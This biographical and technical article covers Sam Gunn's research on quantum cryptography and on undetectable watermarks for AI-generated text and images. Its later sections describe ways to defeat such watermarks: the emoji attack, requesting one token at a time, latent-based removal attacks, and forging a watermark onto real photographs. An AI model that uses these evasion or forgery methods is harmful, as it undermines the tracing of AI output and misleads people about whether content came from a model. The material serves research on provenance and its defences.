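# Sam Gunn: quantum cryptography and the watermarking of AI-generated content

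## Education, career and work on quantum computing

Sam Gunn is a theoretical computer scientist who works on cryptography, quantum computing and the watermarking of AI-generated content. A watermark is a hidden signal that a provider places in an AI model's output during generation and that a detector can later find. From 2023, Gunn co-wrote several of the papers that define when a watermark is undetectable to anyone without a secret key and show how to build one. Undetectability matters because providers have little reason to watermark text or images if doing so lowers their quality, and an undetectable watermark cannot lower it noticeably. With Miranda Christ, he also introduced pseudorandom codes, error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to outsiders. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) treat these codes as equivalent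 to watermarks with strong guarantees of quality and robustness.

Gunn was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, where his adviser was Scott Aaronson, a quantum complexity theorist who later designed a watermark for language models in 2022. He then became a PhD student under Umesh Vazirani in the Theory Group at the University of California, Berkeley. These details come from the author note in Aaronson and Gunn's joint paper in *Theory of Computing*. A Google PhD Fellowship supported him at Berkeley, as he acknowledged in papers from 2022 and 2024. The latest record of his position, a December 2025 paper by Christ and colleagues, lists his affiliation as UC Berkeley but gives no job title.

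### Some ideas from cryptography

An attacker with unlimited time can break almost any cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers usually aim for security against efficient adversaries rather than perfect security. An adversary is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. Trying every 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, and each further bit doubles the work, so exhaustive search is not efficient.

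Something is pseudorandom if it is not truly random but no efficient adversary can tell it from random. The standard tool is a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a number. Anyone with the key gets the same number for the same input, while to anyone else the numbers look random.

Nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that such functions exist. Theorists instead use reductions, which prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also, with a little extra work, solve a problem believed to be hard. The scheme's security therefore depends on the assumption that the problem is hard. One such problem is learning parity with noise (LPN), which involves recovering secret bits from equations with some wrong answers. Without errors, this is easy. For example, if three secret bits satisfy s₁ + s₃ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0, where 1 + 1 counts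 as 0, ordinary elimination gives the secret 0, 1, 1. But if the secret is hundreds of bits long and a tenth of the answers are flipped at random, elimination spreads the errors until the signal is lost, and no efficient method is known. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), pseudorandom codes exist if a strong form of the assumption that LPN is hard holds.

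These ideas apply to language models because the models generate text by random sampling. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible token and drawing one according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The house was" it gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%. The program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes "big" if u is below 0.6 and "large" otherwise.

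To add a watermark, the provider can instead compute u using a pseudorandom function and a secret called the detection key. As long as the numbers are fresh at each step, "big" still comes up 60% of the time as far as any efficient adversary can tell. The detector uses the key to recompute each u and checks whether the words in the text are the ones those numbers would have favoured. In a text from another source, they match only by chance. One word is very weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over a few hundred words. The *CertMark* scheme (2026) works this way, leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and using the key only to determine the randomness of the draw.

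If the model in the example had given "big" a probability of 99.9%, u would hardly have affected the choice, and the word would carry almost no signal. The strength of a watermark therefore depends on the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A watermark should also be undetectable and robust. It is undetectable if no efficient adversary without the key can tell marked from unmarked output, even after many queries to the model. Its robustness is how much someone can alter the marked text or image before the detector fails.

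### How hard is it to fake a quantum computer's score?

Gunn's first well-known result concerns a different kind of statistical test. In 2019 a team at Google announced that its quantum processor had performed a task beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The task, random circuit sampling, is to apply layers of randomly chosen gates to n qubits, measure them, record the resulting string of n bits, and repeat. The circuit determines which strings are more likely. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the field, the processor took about 200 seconds to produce a million samples from circuits with 20 cycles of gates. Google estimated that producing comparable samples classically would take around 10,000 years on a million processor cores.

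Google checked the quality of its samples with linear cross-entropy benchmarking (Linear XEB). A classical supercomputer calculates the probability that a perfect device would output each observed string, and the score is the average of those probabilities. Strings picked uniformly at random score 1/2ⁿ on average. A perfect device should score about 2/2ⁿ, because it produces the likely strings more often. (If the probabilities follow the exponential pattern seen in simulations, a string of probability x/2ⁿ turns up with weight x·e⁻ˣ, and the mean of x under that weight is 2.) Google's largest circuits, which were very noisy, scored roughly 1.002/2ⁿ.

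In *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (2019), Aaronson and Gunn asked whether a classical program could get such a score by cheating. Evidence that the sampling task is hard does not settle this, because a program that printed only the few most likely strings would score very well while getting the overall distribution badly wrong. Earlier evidence that the score was hard to fake also relied on a specific model of the device's noise.

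Their answer was a reduction from a new assumption, XQUATH (the linear cross-entropy quantum threshold assumption). Let p₀ be the probability that a random circuit on n qubits outputs the all-zeros string. One simple way to estimate p₀ is to always guess 1/2ⁿ. Under XQUATH, no polynomial-time classical algorithm can reduce the mean squared error of that guess by even an amount of order 2⁻³ⁿ. This amount is tiny for 53 qubits, the size of Google's circuits, so the assumption is strong.

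The proof is short. Suppose that a cheating program, given any random circuit, reliably returns k distinct strings with an average probability of at least b/2ⁿ, for some b above 1. To estimate p₀ for a circuit C:

1. Pick a random string z and add NOT gates at the end of C wherever z has a 1. In the new circuit z has the probability that the all-zeros string had in C, and the new circuit looks just as random as the old one.
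2. Run the cheating program on the new circuit.
3. If z is among the k strings, estimate b/2ⁿ. Otherwise estimate 1/2ⁿ.

The program's list is independent of z, so z is on it with probability k/2ⁿ. When it is, the estimate beats the lazy one by at least (b − 1)²/2²ⁿ on average. The overall gain is the product, k(b − 1)²/2³ⁿ, which violates XQUATH once k reaches about 1/(b − 1)². The full theorem also covers programs that sometimes fail. Aaronson and Gunn calculated that 4 million samples would meet its conditions at Google's noise level, and Google's team had taken 30 million.

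The theorem concerns only the score, so it holds for any kind of noise in the device. It does not rule out better general methods for calculating a circuit's output probabilities, and the paper lists "Is XQUATH true?" among its open problems. A circuit's output amplitude is a sum over paths, each a sequence of intermediate bit strings. The paper considers an attack that adds up a few of these paths to get a slightly better estimate, but the gain shrinks exponentially with the number of gates, far too fast for the attack to succeed.

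The successful attack used different paths. In *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021) argued that XQUATH fails for most circuit layouts if the original set-up is modified in what they called a reasonable way. Aharonov, Gao and colleagues (2022) then formally refuted it in *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy random circuit sampling*. Vazirani, by then Gunn's doctoral adviser, was one of the 2022 paper's five authors.

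They follow Pauli operators through the circuit instead of bit strings. These are the four elementary operators I, X, Y and Z on a qubit, and their products can describe any quantum state. Bit-string paths all contribute about equally on average, so a few of them give no useful information, but Pauli paths contribute so unequally that a single one is enough to refute XQUATH. One such path has Z on the first qubit and I on all the others at every layer. In each layer, one random gate acts on the Z. The gate could turn it into any of 15 non-trivial Pauli pairs, so the squared weight with which it sends the Z back to itself averages 1/15. After d layers, the gain over the lazy estimator is (1/15)ᵈ, in units in which XQUATH rules out any gain of order 2⁻ⁿ. When depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits, n, (1/15)ᵈ eventually becomes much larger than 2⁻ⁿ, and the assumption is false. *Classically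 estimating observables of noiseless quantum circuits* (2024) extended the refutation to circuits in a brickwork layout with depth up to about three quarters of n, but this attack also fails at larger depths.

The reduction is still valid, but its premise no longer holds for shallow circuits. That does not by itself provide a program that can cheat the test. A sampler built on the single Pauli path has an expected excess score of (1/15)ᵈ, which at 20 layers is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with Google's 0.002. Other spoofing methods did better in practice. Aharonov and colleagues report that an implementation of the algorithm from Gao and colleagues reached roughly 10% of Google's score in one second on one graphics processor. They also report that other classical methods could match the score in a few hours with hundreds of processors, though the computation these methods require grows exponentially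 with size.

The main theorem in that 2022 paper probably did more to weaken hopes of a scalable demonstration. If every gate has a constant rate of noise and the output is sufficiently spread out, a polynomial-time classical algorithm can imitate the noisy device so closely that no test on a polynomial number of samples can tell their outputs apart. The algorithm is too slow to run in practice, and the paper states that it does not address experiments of a fixed size.

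As of October 2026, XQUATH remained unproved in general, according to *Correlations decide a shallow-circuit advantage* (2026). Aaronson and Gunn had relied on numerical evidence even for the easier claim that a noiseless device passes the test, which was proved only in *Ideal random quantum circuits pass the LXEB test* (2026). Experimenters still use the score. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) bases its security on the difficulty of faking the score, while acknowledging the refutation for shallow circuits.

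### Committing to a quantum state

Alice and Bob want to settle a question by tossing a coin over the telephone. Alice should choose heads or tails before Bob tosses, but Bob should not learn her choice until afterwards. A commitment scheme lets her do this by sending the equivalent of a sealed envelope, which she opens later. The scheme is hiding if Bob learns nothing from the sealed envelope, and binding if Alice cannot change what is inside.

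In *Commitments to Quantum States* (2022), Gunn, Nathan Ju, Fermi Ma and Mark Zhandry asked what it should mean to commit to a quantum state. In an existing folklore method, Alice scrambles the state with a random key, sends it, and commits to the key by classical means, but no one had a satisfactory definition of binding. For ordinary messages, binding means that Alice cannot produce two valid openings with different contents. But a referee needs to hold two unknown quantum states at once to check that they differ, and a cheating Alice might be able to open the commitment one way and then alter it to open another way, without ever having both openings at once.

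Their definition, swap binding, gets round this. Alice applies a public operation to her state together with some blank qubits, which yields two parts, C and D. She sends C as the commitment and keeps D. To open, she sends D, and the receiver reverses the operation and checks that the blank qubits are blank again. The security test is a game:

1. The adversary hands over both C and D, and a referee checks that they open correctly.
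2. The referee flips a coin. On heads the referee leaves the message alone, and on tails swaps it for junk.
3. The referee redoes the commitment and returns only D.
4. The adversary guesses which way the coin fell.

The scheme is binding if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than chance. In other words, once the sender has sent C, the message is hidden from them. The definition also preserves entanglement, so someone who commits separately to the two halves of an entangled pair and opens both must open them to the same entangled pair.

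Hiding means that C alone reveals nothing about the message, and binding now means the same for D. Sending D in place of C therefore turns a scheme with unconditional hiding and computational binding into one with computational hiding and unconditional binding. Classical commitments have no known counterpart to this. The concurrent paper *From the Hardness of Detecting Superpositions to Cryptography* (2022) contains a similar conversion for quantum commitments to classical messages, under somewhat different definitions.

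The main construction is a succinct commitment, one much shorter than its message. In the folklore method, the commitment is always longer than the state. Gunn and colleagues showed how to commit to a state of any polynomial size with only λ qubits, where λ is the security parameter. The construction needs a single-use encryption scheme that protects λ + 1 qubits with a key of λ bits. Such a scheme exists if one-way functions (functions easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, and possibly even under a weaker assumption.

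They used the construction to build a succinct argument, in which a prover convinces a verifier with far less communication than sending a full proof. In Joe Kilian's classical version from 1992, the prover commits to a long, specially encoded proof and opens only the few places that the verifier asks to see. The quantum version takes three messages, works for every problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), and relies on weaker assumptions than Kilian's. If a well-known conjecture about quantum proofs holds, the quantum version also works for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP.

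Proving security was the hard part. The usual argument rewinds a cheating prover, recording each answer before asking another question, but nobody can copy a quantum answer to record it. Gunn and colleagues instead replace the answer with junk, and swap binding guarantees that the prover cannot detect the replacement. The prover then loses part of the proof, which rules out the known technique for restoring the prover to working order, so they had to devise another.

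### Other quantum papers

Certified randomness means producing numbers that a sceptic will accept as random without trusting the device that made them. Gunn co-wrote *On Certified Randomness from Fourier Sampling or Random Circuit Sampling* (Bassirian, Bouland and colleagues, 2021), which proved in an idealised model that any efficient quantum device passing a certain test must generate a large amount of randomness, although checking the test takes exponential time.

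Gunn continued to work on quantum computing after he began to publish on watermarks in 2023. His publication list in the csauthors database includes papers on both subjects in 2023 and 2024. *How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2023), written with Andrea Coladangelo, is about uses for a method of scrambling quantum programs so that two programs with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. A 2024 conference paper with Thiago Bergamaschi and Louis Golowich is on approximate quantum error-correcting codes, which may recover a state with a slight inaccuracy, and how close they come to a theoretical limit called the quantum Singleton bound.

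In *Classical Commitments to Quantum States*, Gunn, Kalai and colleagues (2024) replaced the quantum envelope with an ordinary string of bits, from which the prover can later open each qubit in either of two measurement bases. In *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, Gunn and Movassagh (2024) proposed a quantum token that lets its holder run a program, such as a generative AI model, exactly once. The program's output must be unpredictable enough, because the holder could rewind the token after running a deterministic program and run it again.

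## The first undetectable watermarks for text, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, Gunn's former adviser, took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where his main project was a watermark for the company's GPT models. He outlined it that November in a talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, and gave its exact rule in April 2023 on the podcast AXRP.

At each step the model gives every candidate token i a probability pᵢ. A pseudorandom function takes the candidate and the four tokens before it and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The program then picks the candidate with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). Suppose "big" has a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and their values of r are 0.5 and 0.8. Then "big" gets 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and "large" gets 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57, so the program picks "large".

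This rule leaves the model's probabilities intact. The candidate with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is also the one with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is uniformly random, that quantity has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ, and the chance that event i comes first is exactly pᵢ.

The chosen tokens tend to have values of r close to 1. The detector recomputes r for each token from only the text and the key, then adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). Aaronson proved that the number of tokens it needs grows as log(1/α)/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal with a few hundred tokens.

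The weakness appears when the same words recur. If a user gets the model to continue "and the house was" a hundred times, an unmarked model writes "big" about 60 times and "large" about 40. The marked model uses the same values of r each time, so it writes the same word a hundred times. Using more than five tokens would make such repeats rarer, but an edit to one word would spoil more of the signal.

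Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, changed the model's probabilities themselves. Before each token, their program hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the model may use only green tokens, so if "Obama" is red after "Barack", it cannot write "Barack Obama". A softer version adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise about 7.4-fold. If "big" is green and "large" is red, the probability of "big" rises from 60% to 92%. If the colours are the other way round, it drops to 17%. The average of these is 54% rather than the original 60%, so the watermark changes the overall probabilities of even a single word.

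The detector counts green tokens. When the lists are the same size, about half the tokens in unmarked text are green. An unmarked 200-token passage has more than 128 green tokens only about three times in 100,000. Marked passages of that length from a small open model, OPT-1.3B, averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were low-entropy, typically ones the model had memorised.

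According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), the green-list scheme is not undetectable because it changes the distribution over tokens. A user can expose it by repeating a prompt and counting how often each word comes next.

### Using the text as its own seed

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defined undetectability through a game. An efficient adversary can query the original model and a second model, which is either the original or the watermarked version. It chooses its prompts freely, adapting them to earlier answers, and then guesses whether the second model is watermarked. The watermark is undetectable if the probability that the adversary guesses "watermarked" differs between the two cases by only a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key grows.

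They also required soundness, meaning the detector has a negligible chance of flagging any text written independently of the key. They had false accusations against students in mind. An adversary with unlimited computing power could defeat any such watermark by collecting a moderate number of responses and trying every possible key on them.

A warm-up scheme in the paper meets the definition of undetectability by brute force. The program generates whole responses, feeding each to a keyed pseudorandom function, until the function's output starts with, say, ten zero bits. It then returns that response. As long as no response comes up twice, the test's results are effectively random and unrelated to the content, so it favours no kind of response. But each answer takes about 1,000 attempts, and the detector wrongly flags about one text in 1,000.

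The main scheme needs only one attempt. It treats text as a string of bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and sets each bit to 1 if a pseudorandom number is at most the model's probability of a 1. If the pseudorandom function's only input were the bit's position, every response would use the same sequence of numbers, and a user who repeated a question would always get the same answer. Each response therefore needs its own label, which the detector must be able to recover from the text.

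Christ and colleagues made the opening of the response serve as the label:

1. Generate bits with true randomness. For each one, add −log₂ of its probability to a running total, the empirical entropy. A bit with a probability of one half adds 1, and a certain bit adds nothing.
2. When the total reaches λ, the security parameter, take the text so far as the seed.
3. From then on, compute each u from the key, the seed and the bit's position.

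Each possible seed occurs with probability at most 2^−λ, so two responses almost never share one, even if they answer the same prompt. Each response gets fresh numbers, and anyone who could detect the watermark without the key could also break the pseudorandom function. An example essay in Christ and colleagues' talk slides has a 40-bit seed, enough for about a million responses to the same prompt before a repeat becomes likely.

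For each bit after the seed, the detector recomputes u and scores ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In unmarked text, u is unrelated to the bit, and the average score is 1. In marked text, a 1 appears only when u is at most p, which raises the average to 1 + ln 2 × H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the bit. The average is 1.69 when 0 and 1 are equally likely, but only 1.06 when the model gives one of them a probability of 99%. The seed's endpoint is unknown, so the detector tries every possible position and flags the text if, for any of them, the L bits that follow have a total score above L + λ√L.

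To clear that margin, a response needs empirical entropy on the order of λ√L. The paper leaves open whether a scheme could offer the same guarantees with less, but it proves that no undetectable scheme can mark text with very little entropy. If a prompt has only one possible answer, such as a list of the first 200 primes, any change to the answer is visible. More generally, a response with t bits of empirical entropy has a probability of 2^−t, so an adversary can measure how often each such response appears by making somewhat more than 2^t queries. Marking these responses must change their frequencies, which the adversary will notice. This is easy at 10 bits, where each response has a probability of about one in 1,000, but infeasible at 100 bits.

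### What edits do to the seed

If someone changes a single word of the seed, the pseudorandom function returns unrelated numbers, and the rest of the text scores like unmarked text. Christ and colleagues' second version limits the damage by dividing the response into blocks, each of which seeds the next. The detector needs only two consecutive intact blocks, so it can also work on an excerpt. Light editing throughout the text still defeats it, as does the "emoji attack", in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis.

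Aaronson's scheme and the green lists have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they take their seeds from shorter runs of text. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) described how a longer seed makes a watermark harder to detect but easier to break. If each choice depends on the previous ℓ bits, the watermark survives only if errors affect well under one bit in ℓ, and repeats start to reveal it after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples.

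Users who can specify how a response begins can evade any undetectable watermark by requesting one token at a time, each time supplying the text so far. Each new token must follow almost exactly the original model's distribution, or the watermark would be detectable. The assembled text is therefore practically the same as unmarked text, which a sound detector does not flag. Christ and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, an 8,000-token response from GPT-4 would cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

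### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn removed the need for a seed in the text by introducing pseudorandom codes. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that it survives damage, but that structure is usually easy to detect. In a pseudorandom code, an efficient adversary without the decoding key cannot detect the structure, however many codewords it collects. With the key, the decoder detects even a damaged codeword and rejects any string unrelated to the code.

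To watermark a response, the program draws a fresh codeword and uses its bits in place of the model's random bits. Suppose the next bit of text should be 1 with probability 0.3. The program writes 1 with probability 0.6 if the code bit is 1, and always writes 0 if the code bit is 0. Code bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall probability of writing 1 is still 0.3. If that probability should be 0.7, the program always writes 1 when the code bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 0.4 when the code bit is 0.

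In both cases the text bit matches the code bit 80% of the time. The bits always match when the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, but only 51% of the time when it is 99% sure of one of them. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, which the detector tries to decode. The decoder handles mismatches caused by the model's certainty and by a user's later edits in the same way, as errors to correct. The same approach can work for other media, including images.

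To make each codeword, the encoder picks new secret bits, lists the answers to a set of LPN equations, and deliberately makes a few of the answers wrong. The provider chooses the equations so that certain small groups, called parity checks, cancel out. For example, s₁ + s₂, s₂ + s₃ and s₁ + s₃ always add up to 0, because each secret bit appears twice. The detection key is the list of parity checks, and the detector counts how many hold.

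Errors weaken this signal but do not erase it. If 10% of the bits are wrong, a check on three bits still holds when none or exactly two of its bits are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.756. Out of 1,000 checks, about 756 hold in marked text, compared with about 500 in unmarked text, where the count typically varies by only about 16.

Three-bit checks would be unsafe because an attacker could test every set of three positions on a large sample of codewords. Longer checks are harder to find but give a weaker signal. With ten bits per check, only about 554 in 1,000 would hold. Christ and Gunn therefore made the number of bits per check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. The number of possible checks then grows faster than any polynomial, while the signal remains strong enough to measure.

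The security proof has two parts. First, the noisy answers must look random even to someone who knows the equations, which is what the LPN assumption provides. Second, the equations must not reveal which groups cancel. Christ and Gunn gave two ways to ensure this:

- Assume that the planted XOR problem is hard. This is the problem of telling whether someone has hidden a small cancelling group among random equations.
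- Use so few secret bits that the equations are almost perfectly random, and even unlimited computing power could not find a pattern in them. With so few secret bits, LPN must withstand much longer attacks, taking about 2^√m steps for m secret bits.

In both cases the equations can be public, and only the checks need to stay secret.

An early version of the paper had two errors. It assumed that planted XOR was hard for a range of parameters in which an attack was already known. An anonymous reviewer pointed this out, and a different choice of parameters avoided the attack. The proof of robustness also did not account for the possibility that, in a long response, the errors in one codeword could depend on earlier codewords. Christ and Gunn fixed the second error by combining each codeword with a random mask.

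### Cropping, substitutions and deletions

A long response contains many short codewords, so an excerpt is enough to detect the watermark if it includes a whole codeword and has enough entropy. The watermark also survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half.

Deletions are harder, because removing one bit shifts all the later ones, so the checks are applied to the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn encoded each code bit as a block of random bits whose majority matches it. In a block of T random bits, one value typically outnumbers the other by about √T. After random deletions, the detector divides the remaining bits into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. These blocks are slightly misaligned with the originals, but most of their bits come from the right block, so the majorities are right more often than not, and the code corrects the rest.

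This works for any constant rate of random deletions below 100%, if the text has high entropy and does not repeat words too often. It gave the first undetectable watermark that could resist an emoji attack in which the emojis appear at random places.

Christ and Gunn also addressed a problem that Aaronson had raised on AXRP. He wanted a watermark that anyone could check but only the provider could insert, and did not know how to build one. Publishing an ordinary detection key would let people edit a text until the detector stopped flagging it, or forge the watermark on text the model never wrote. Aaronson recalled in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI feared attackers would use even a public checking website.

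Christ and Gunn solved this by encoding a digital signature of the preceding text in the codewords. Anyone can verify the signature, but only the provider can produce it. This public check is designed to fail if someone has altered the signed passage, since otherwise a user could add something offensive and still attribute it to the model. A separate secret-key detector still recognises edited text.

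### Does a watermark need to be undetectable?

In 2023 Christ, Gunn and Zamir called undetectability and soundness "completely crucial". They cited providers' reluctance to degrade their own models and the risk that any noticeable change could have side effects. The 2024 paper argued that people use language models for so many purposes that nobody can test a watermark's effect on quality in all of them. If no efficient test can tell marked text from unmarked text, then no efficiently computable measure of quality, existing or future, can show a loss.

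Christ and Gunn conceded that a watermark may not need to be undetectable. Undetectability is essential in steganography, which aims to hide that a message exists, but a watermarked model might change noticeably and still produce equally good text. Their argument therefore does not show that green lists harm quality. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported a negligible effect on quality, but tests like theirs cannot cover every use.

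### Low-entropy text

Christ and Gunn's robustness guarantee is hard to apply to real vocabularies. According to Mazor, Morgan and Pass's *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), if the program writes each token as a string of bits, the guarantee requires a constant fraction of the tokens to have entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Random errors in those bits also do not correspond to edits a person would make to words.

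Mazor and colleagues built an undetectable scheme that works on whole tokens. Whatever the vocabulary size, it requires only that a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage have one bit of entropy each, as in a choice between two equally likely words. This is consistent with the 2023 limit, which concerns the total entropy of a passage. The 2023 scheme can work with even less entropy per token, but it needs long stretches of text to remain unchanged.

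The new scheme relies on the stronger form of the LPN assumption and tolerates random substitutions of just under half the tokens, including swaps for synonyms. It can also handle random deletions, but only if the errors from embedding the codeword are evenly random. Mazor and colleagues consider this condition rather unrealistic for ordinary prose, where words depend on one another and many are predictable.

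They also explained why, when each token carries only one bit, no scheme can withstand an attacker who chooses which half of the tokens to change. Suppose a model writes a long series of "Zero" and "One" by tossing a fair coin. By changing up to half the words, an attacker can turn it into any of about half of all possible series. A detector that still recognised all of these would also flag about half of all coin-toss series written without a watermark.

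## Watermarks for images and open models, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Gunn and his co-authors released two papers that extended watermarking beyond text generated on a provider's own servers, one to images and the other to language models whose weights anyone can download. He wrote the image paper with Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, who were also at Berkeley. In 2023 Zhao and other colleagues had shown that regenerating an image with another AI model could remove an invisible watermark added to its pixels.

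### Hiding a codeword in an image

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes an image out of random noise. It starts with the initial latent, a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and refines the numbers over many steps to fit the prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts with 16,384 numbers.

Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, put the watermark in the signs of the random numbers that a diffusion model starts from, called the latent. For each image, the program draws a fresh codeword from a pseudorandom code, with one bit for each number. It draws the numbers as usual and keeps their sizes, but takes their signs from the codeword. If the first three numbers are 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2, and the codeword starts with minus, minus, plus, the latent starts with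 −0.8, −1.3 and 0.2. The diffusion model then runs as normal and needs no retraining.

The signs in an ordinary latent are random and independent of the magnitudes, so a latent with pseudorandom signs looks ordinary. Anyone who could efficiently tell marked images from unmarked ones could therefore break the code's pseudorandomness.

The detector estimates the initial latent by encoding the pixels and running the diffusion process in reverse, without the prompt. It then tests the code's parity checks on the signs of the recovered values, giving more weight to values further from zero because their signs are less likely to be wrong. Under the paper's default estimate of the error, a recovered value of 2 has the right sign about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for a value of 0.1. The provider sets the acceptable false positive rate when creating the key, and Gunn and colleagues proved that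 the detector does not exceed that rate for any image made independently of the key.

The proof of undetectability does not fully cover the version they tested, because it requires longer parity checks than the three-bit ones they used in most experiments. They advised against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical. Two-bit checks made the watermark more robust, but fast attacks on the watermark's undetectability with them already existed.

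### The 2024 experiments

Gunn and colleagues compared their watermark with eight others on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Five of these, including StegaStamp, which uses a neural network to hide a message, alter a finished image. The other three act during generation. Stable Signature fine-tunes the decoder, Tree-Ring sets a ring-shaped pattern of frequencies in the latent to zero, and Gaussian Shading uses the same secret pattern of signs for every image.

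They used three standard measures of image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the Inception Score is higher when images are recognisable and varied. On two sets of prompts, the new watermark was the only one to stay within three standard errors of unmarked images on every measure. On prompts written for Stable Diffusion, the FID was 63.5 for unmarked images, 63.7 with the new watermark, 68.7 with Tree-Ring and 69.9 with Gaussian Shading.

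Gaussian Shading shows why it matters to test many images together. Each image alone has the right distribution, but images made with the same key resemble one another. In images generated from a prompt for a red rose breaking through ice, the flower was always in the same place. The new scheme avoids this by using a fresh codeword for each image.

To test detectability, they trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It learned to recognise every other watermark they tested perfectly. With their own watermark, it memorised the training images but was right only 50% of the time on new ones, no better than guessing.

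They also tried ten kinds of removal attack, including blurring, compression and regeneration with another model. At a false positive rate of 1%, no attack brought detection below 99% while keeping the FID under 70. Heavy JPEG compression reduced detection to 94% but visibly blurred the images. Of the three watermarks that affected image quality least, the new one was the most robust. StegaStamp, which degrades images more, held up better against some strong attacks by an attacker who knows the model's image encoder.

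The watermark can also carry a message, such as a timestamp, a user's ID or a digital signature. The decoder recovered 512 bits, or 64 characters of plain text, almost as robustly as the detector found the watermark. It could reliably read up to 2,500 bits if nobody had attacked the image.

Gunn and colleagues also suggested giving the detection key only to large distributors such as Meta and X, which could then filter AI-generated disinformation without interfering in people's private use of images. Providers would also have less reason to fear losing customers who want unmarked output.

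### Removal and forgery since 2024

Later work showed that an undetectable watermark is not necessarily hard to remove. An attacker who got an image from the provider already knows it is marked. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, found that such an attacker can work out which small changes to the latent would most damage the watermark. In some settings, this attack removed the watermark with a fifteenth of the distortion needed with random noise.

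Their defence applies a secret rotation to the latent, so the attacker no longer knows which changes matter. They proved that, with this rotation and suitable codes, an attacker who sees many marked images but cannot use the detector does no better than by adding random noise.

The condition about the detector matters because an attacker who can submit a batch of queries to the detector can recover the rotation and use it against every later image. Lee and Chang (2026) showed this in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* and introduced a scheme that adds a fresh secret transformation for each image. They proved that no efficient attacker limited to such batches can do noticeably better against the new scheme than someone adding random noise about 41% larger. The guarantee does not cover attackers who choose each query based on earlier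 answers.

In 2024 Gunn and colleagues tested a forgery attack that trains a classifier to recognise the watermark and then alters unmarked images to fool the classifier. The attack failed because the classifier could not learn the watermark. They described these tests as limited and noted that adding digital signatures would make a scheme provably resistant to forgery.

However, a forger does not need to recognise the watermark. According to *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), someone with a single marked image and another diffusion model can transfer the image's watermark to a real photograph or to new content. This could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, or make a provider appear responsible for a harmful image.

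Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the sizes of the latent's numbers, which the original scheme leaves random. The program makes a draft image, encodes a summary of its content in the sizes, and generates the final image from a latent with the same signs. A forger who copies the latent also copies the summary, which does not match the forged image, so the detector can report the forgery as well as reject it. In tests with captions from a standard dataset, the detector accepted none of the forgeries placed on existing images, while an earlier defence called SemBind accepted up to 55%. For forgeries with newly generated content, the new defence accepted at most 1.8% and SemBind up to 46.2%. The new defence preserves undetectability, but its resistance to forgery also depends on keeping the network that writes the summaries secret.

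### Is strong watermarking impossible?

The proofs about removal limit how much an attacker may distort the latent. In practice, attackers may change as much as they like if the result is still good. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, called a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark need only survive specified changes, such as a limited number of word substitutions. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

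- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a feasible number of them can lead from the original to an almost random good response.

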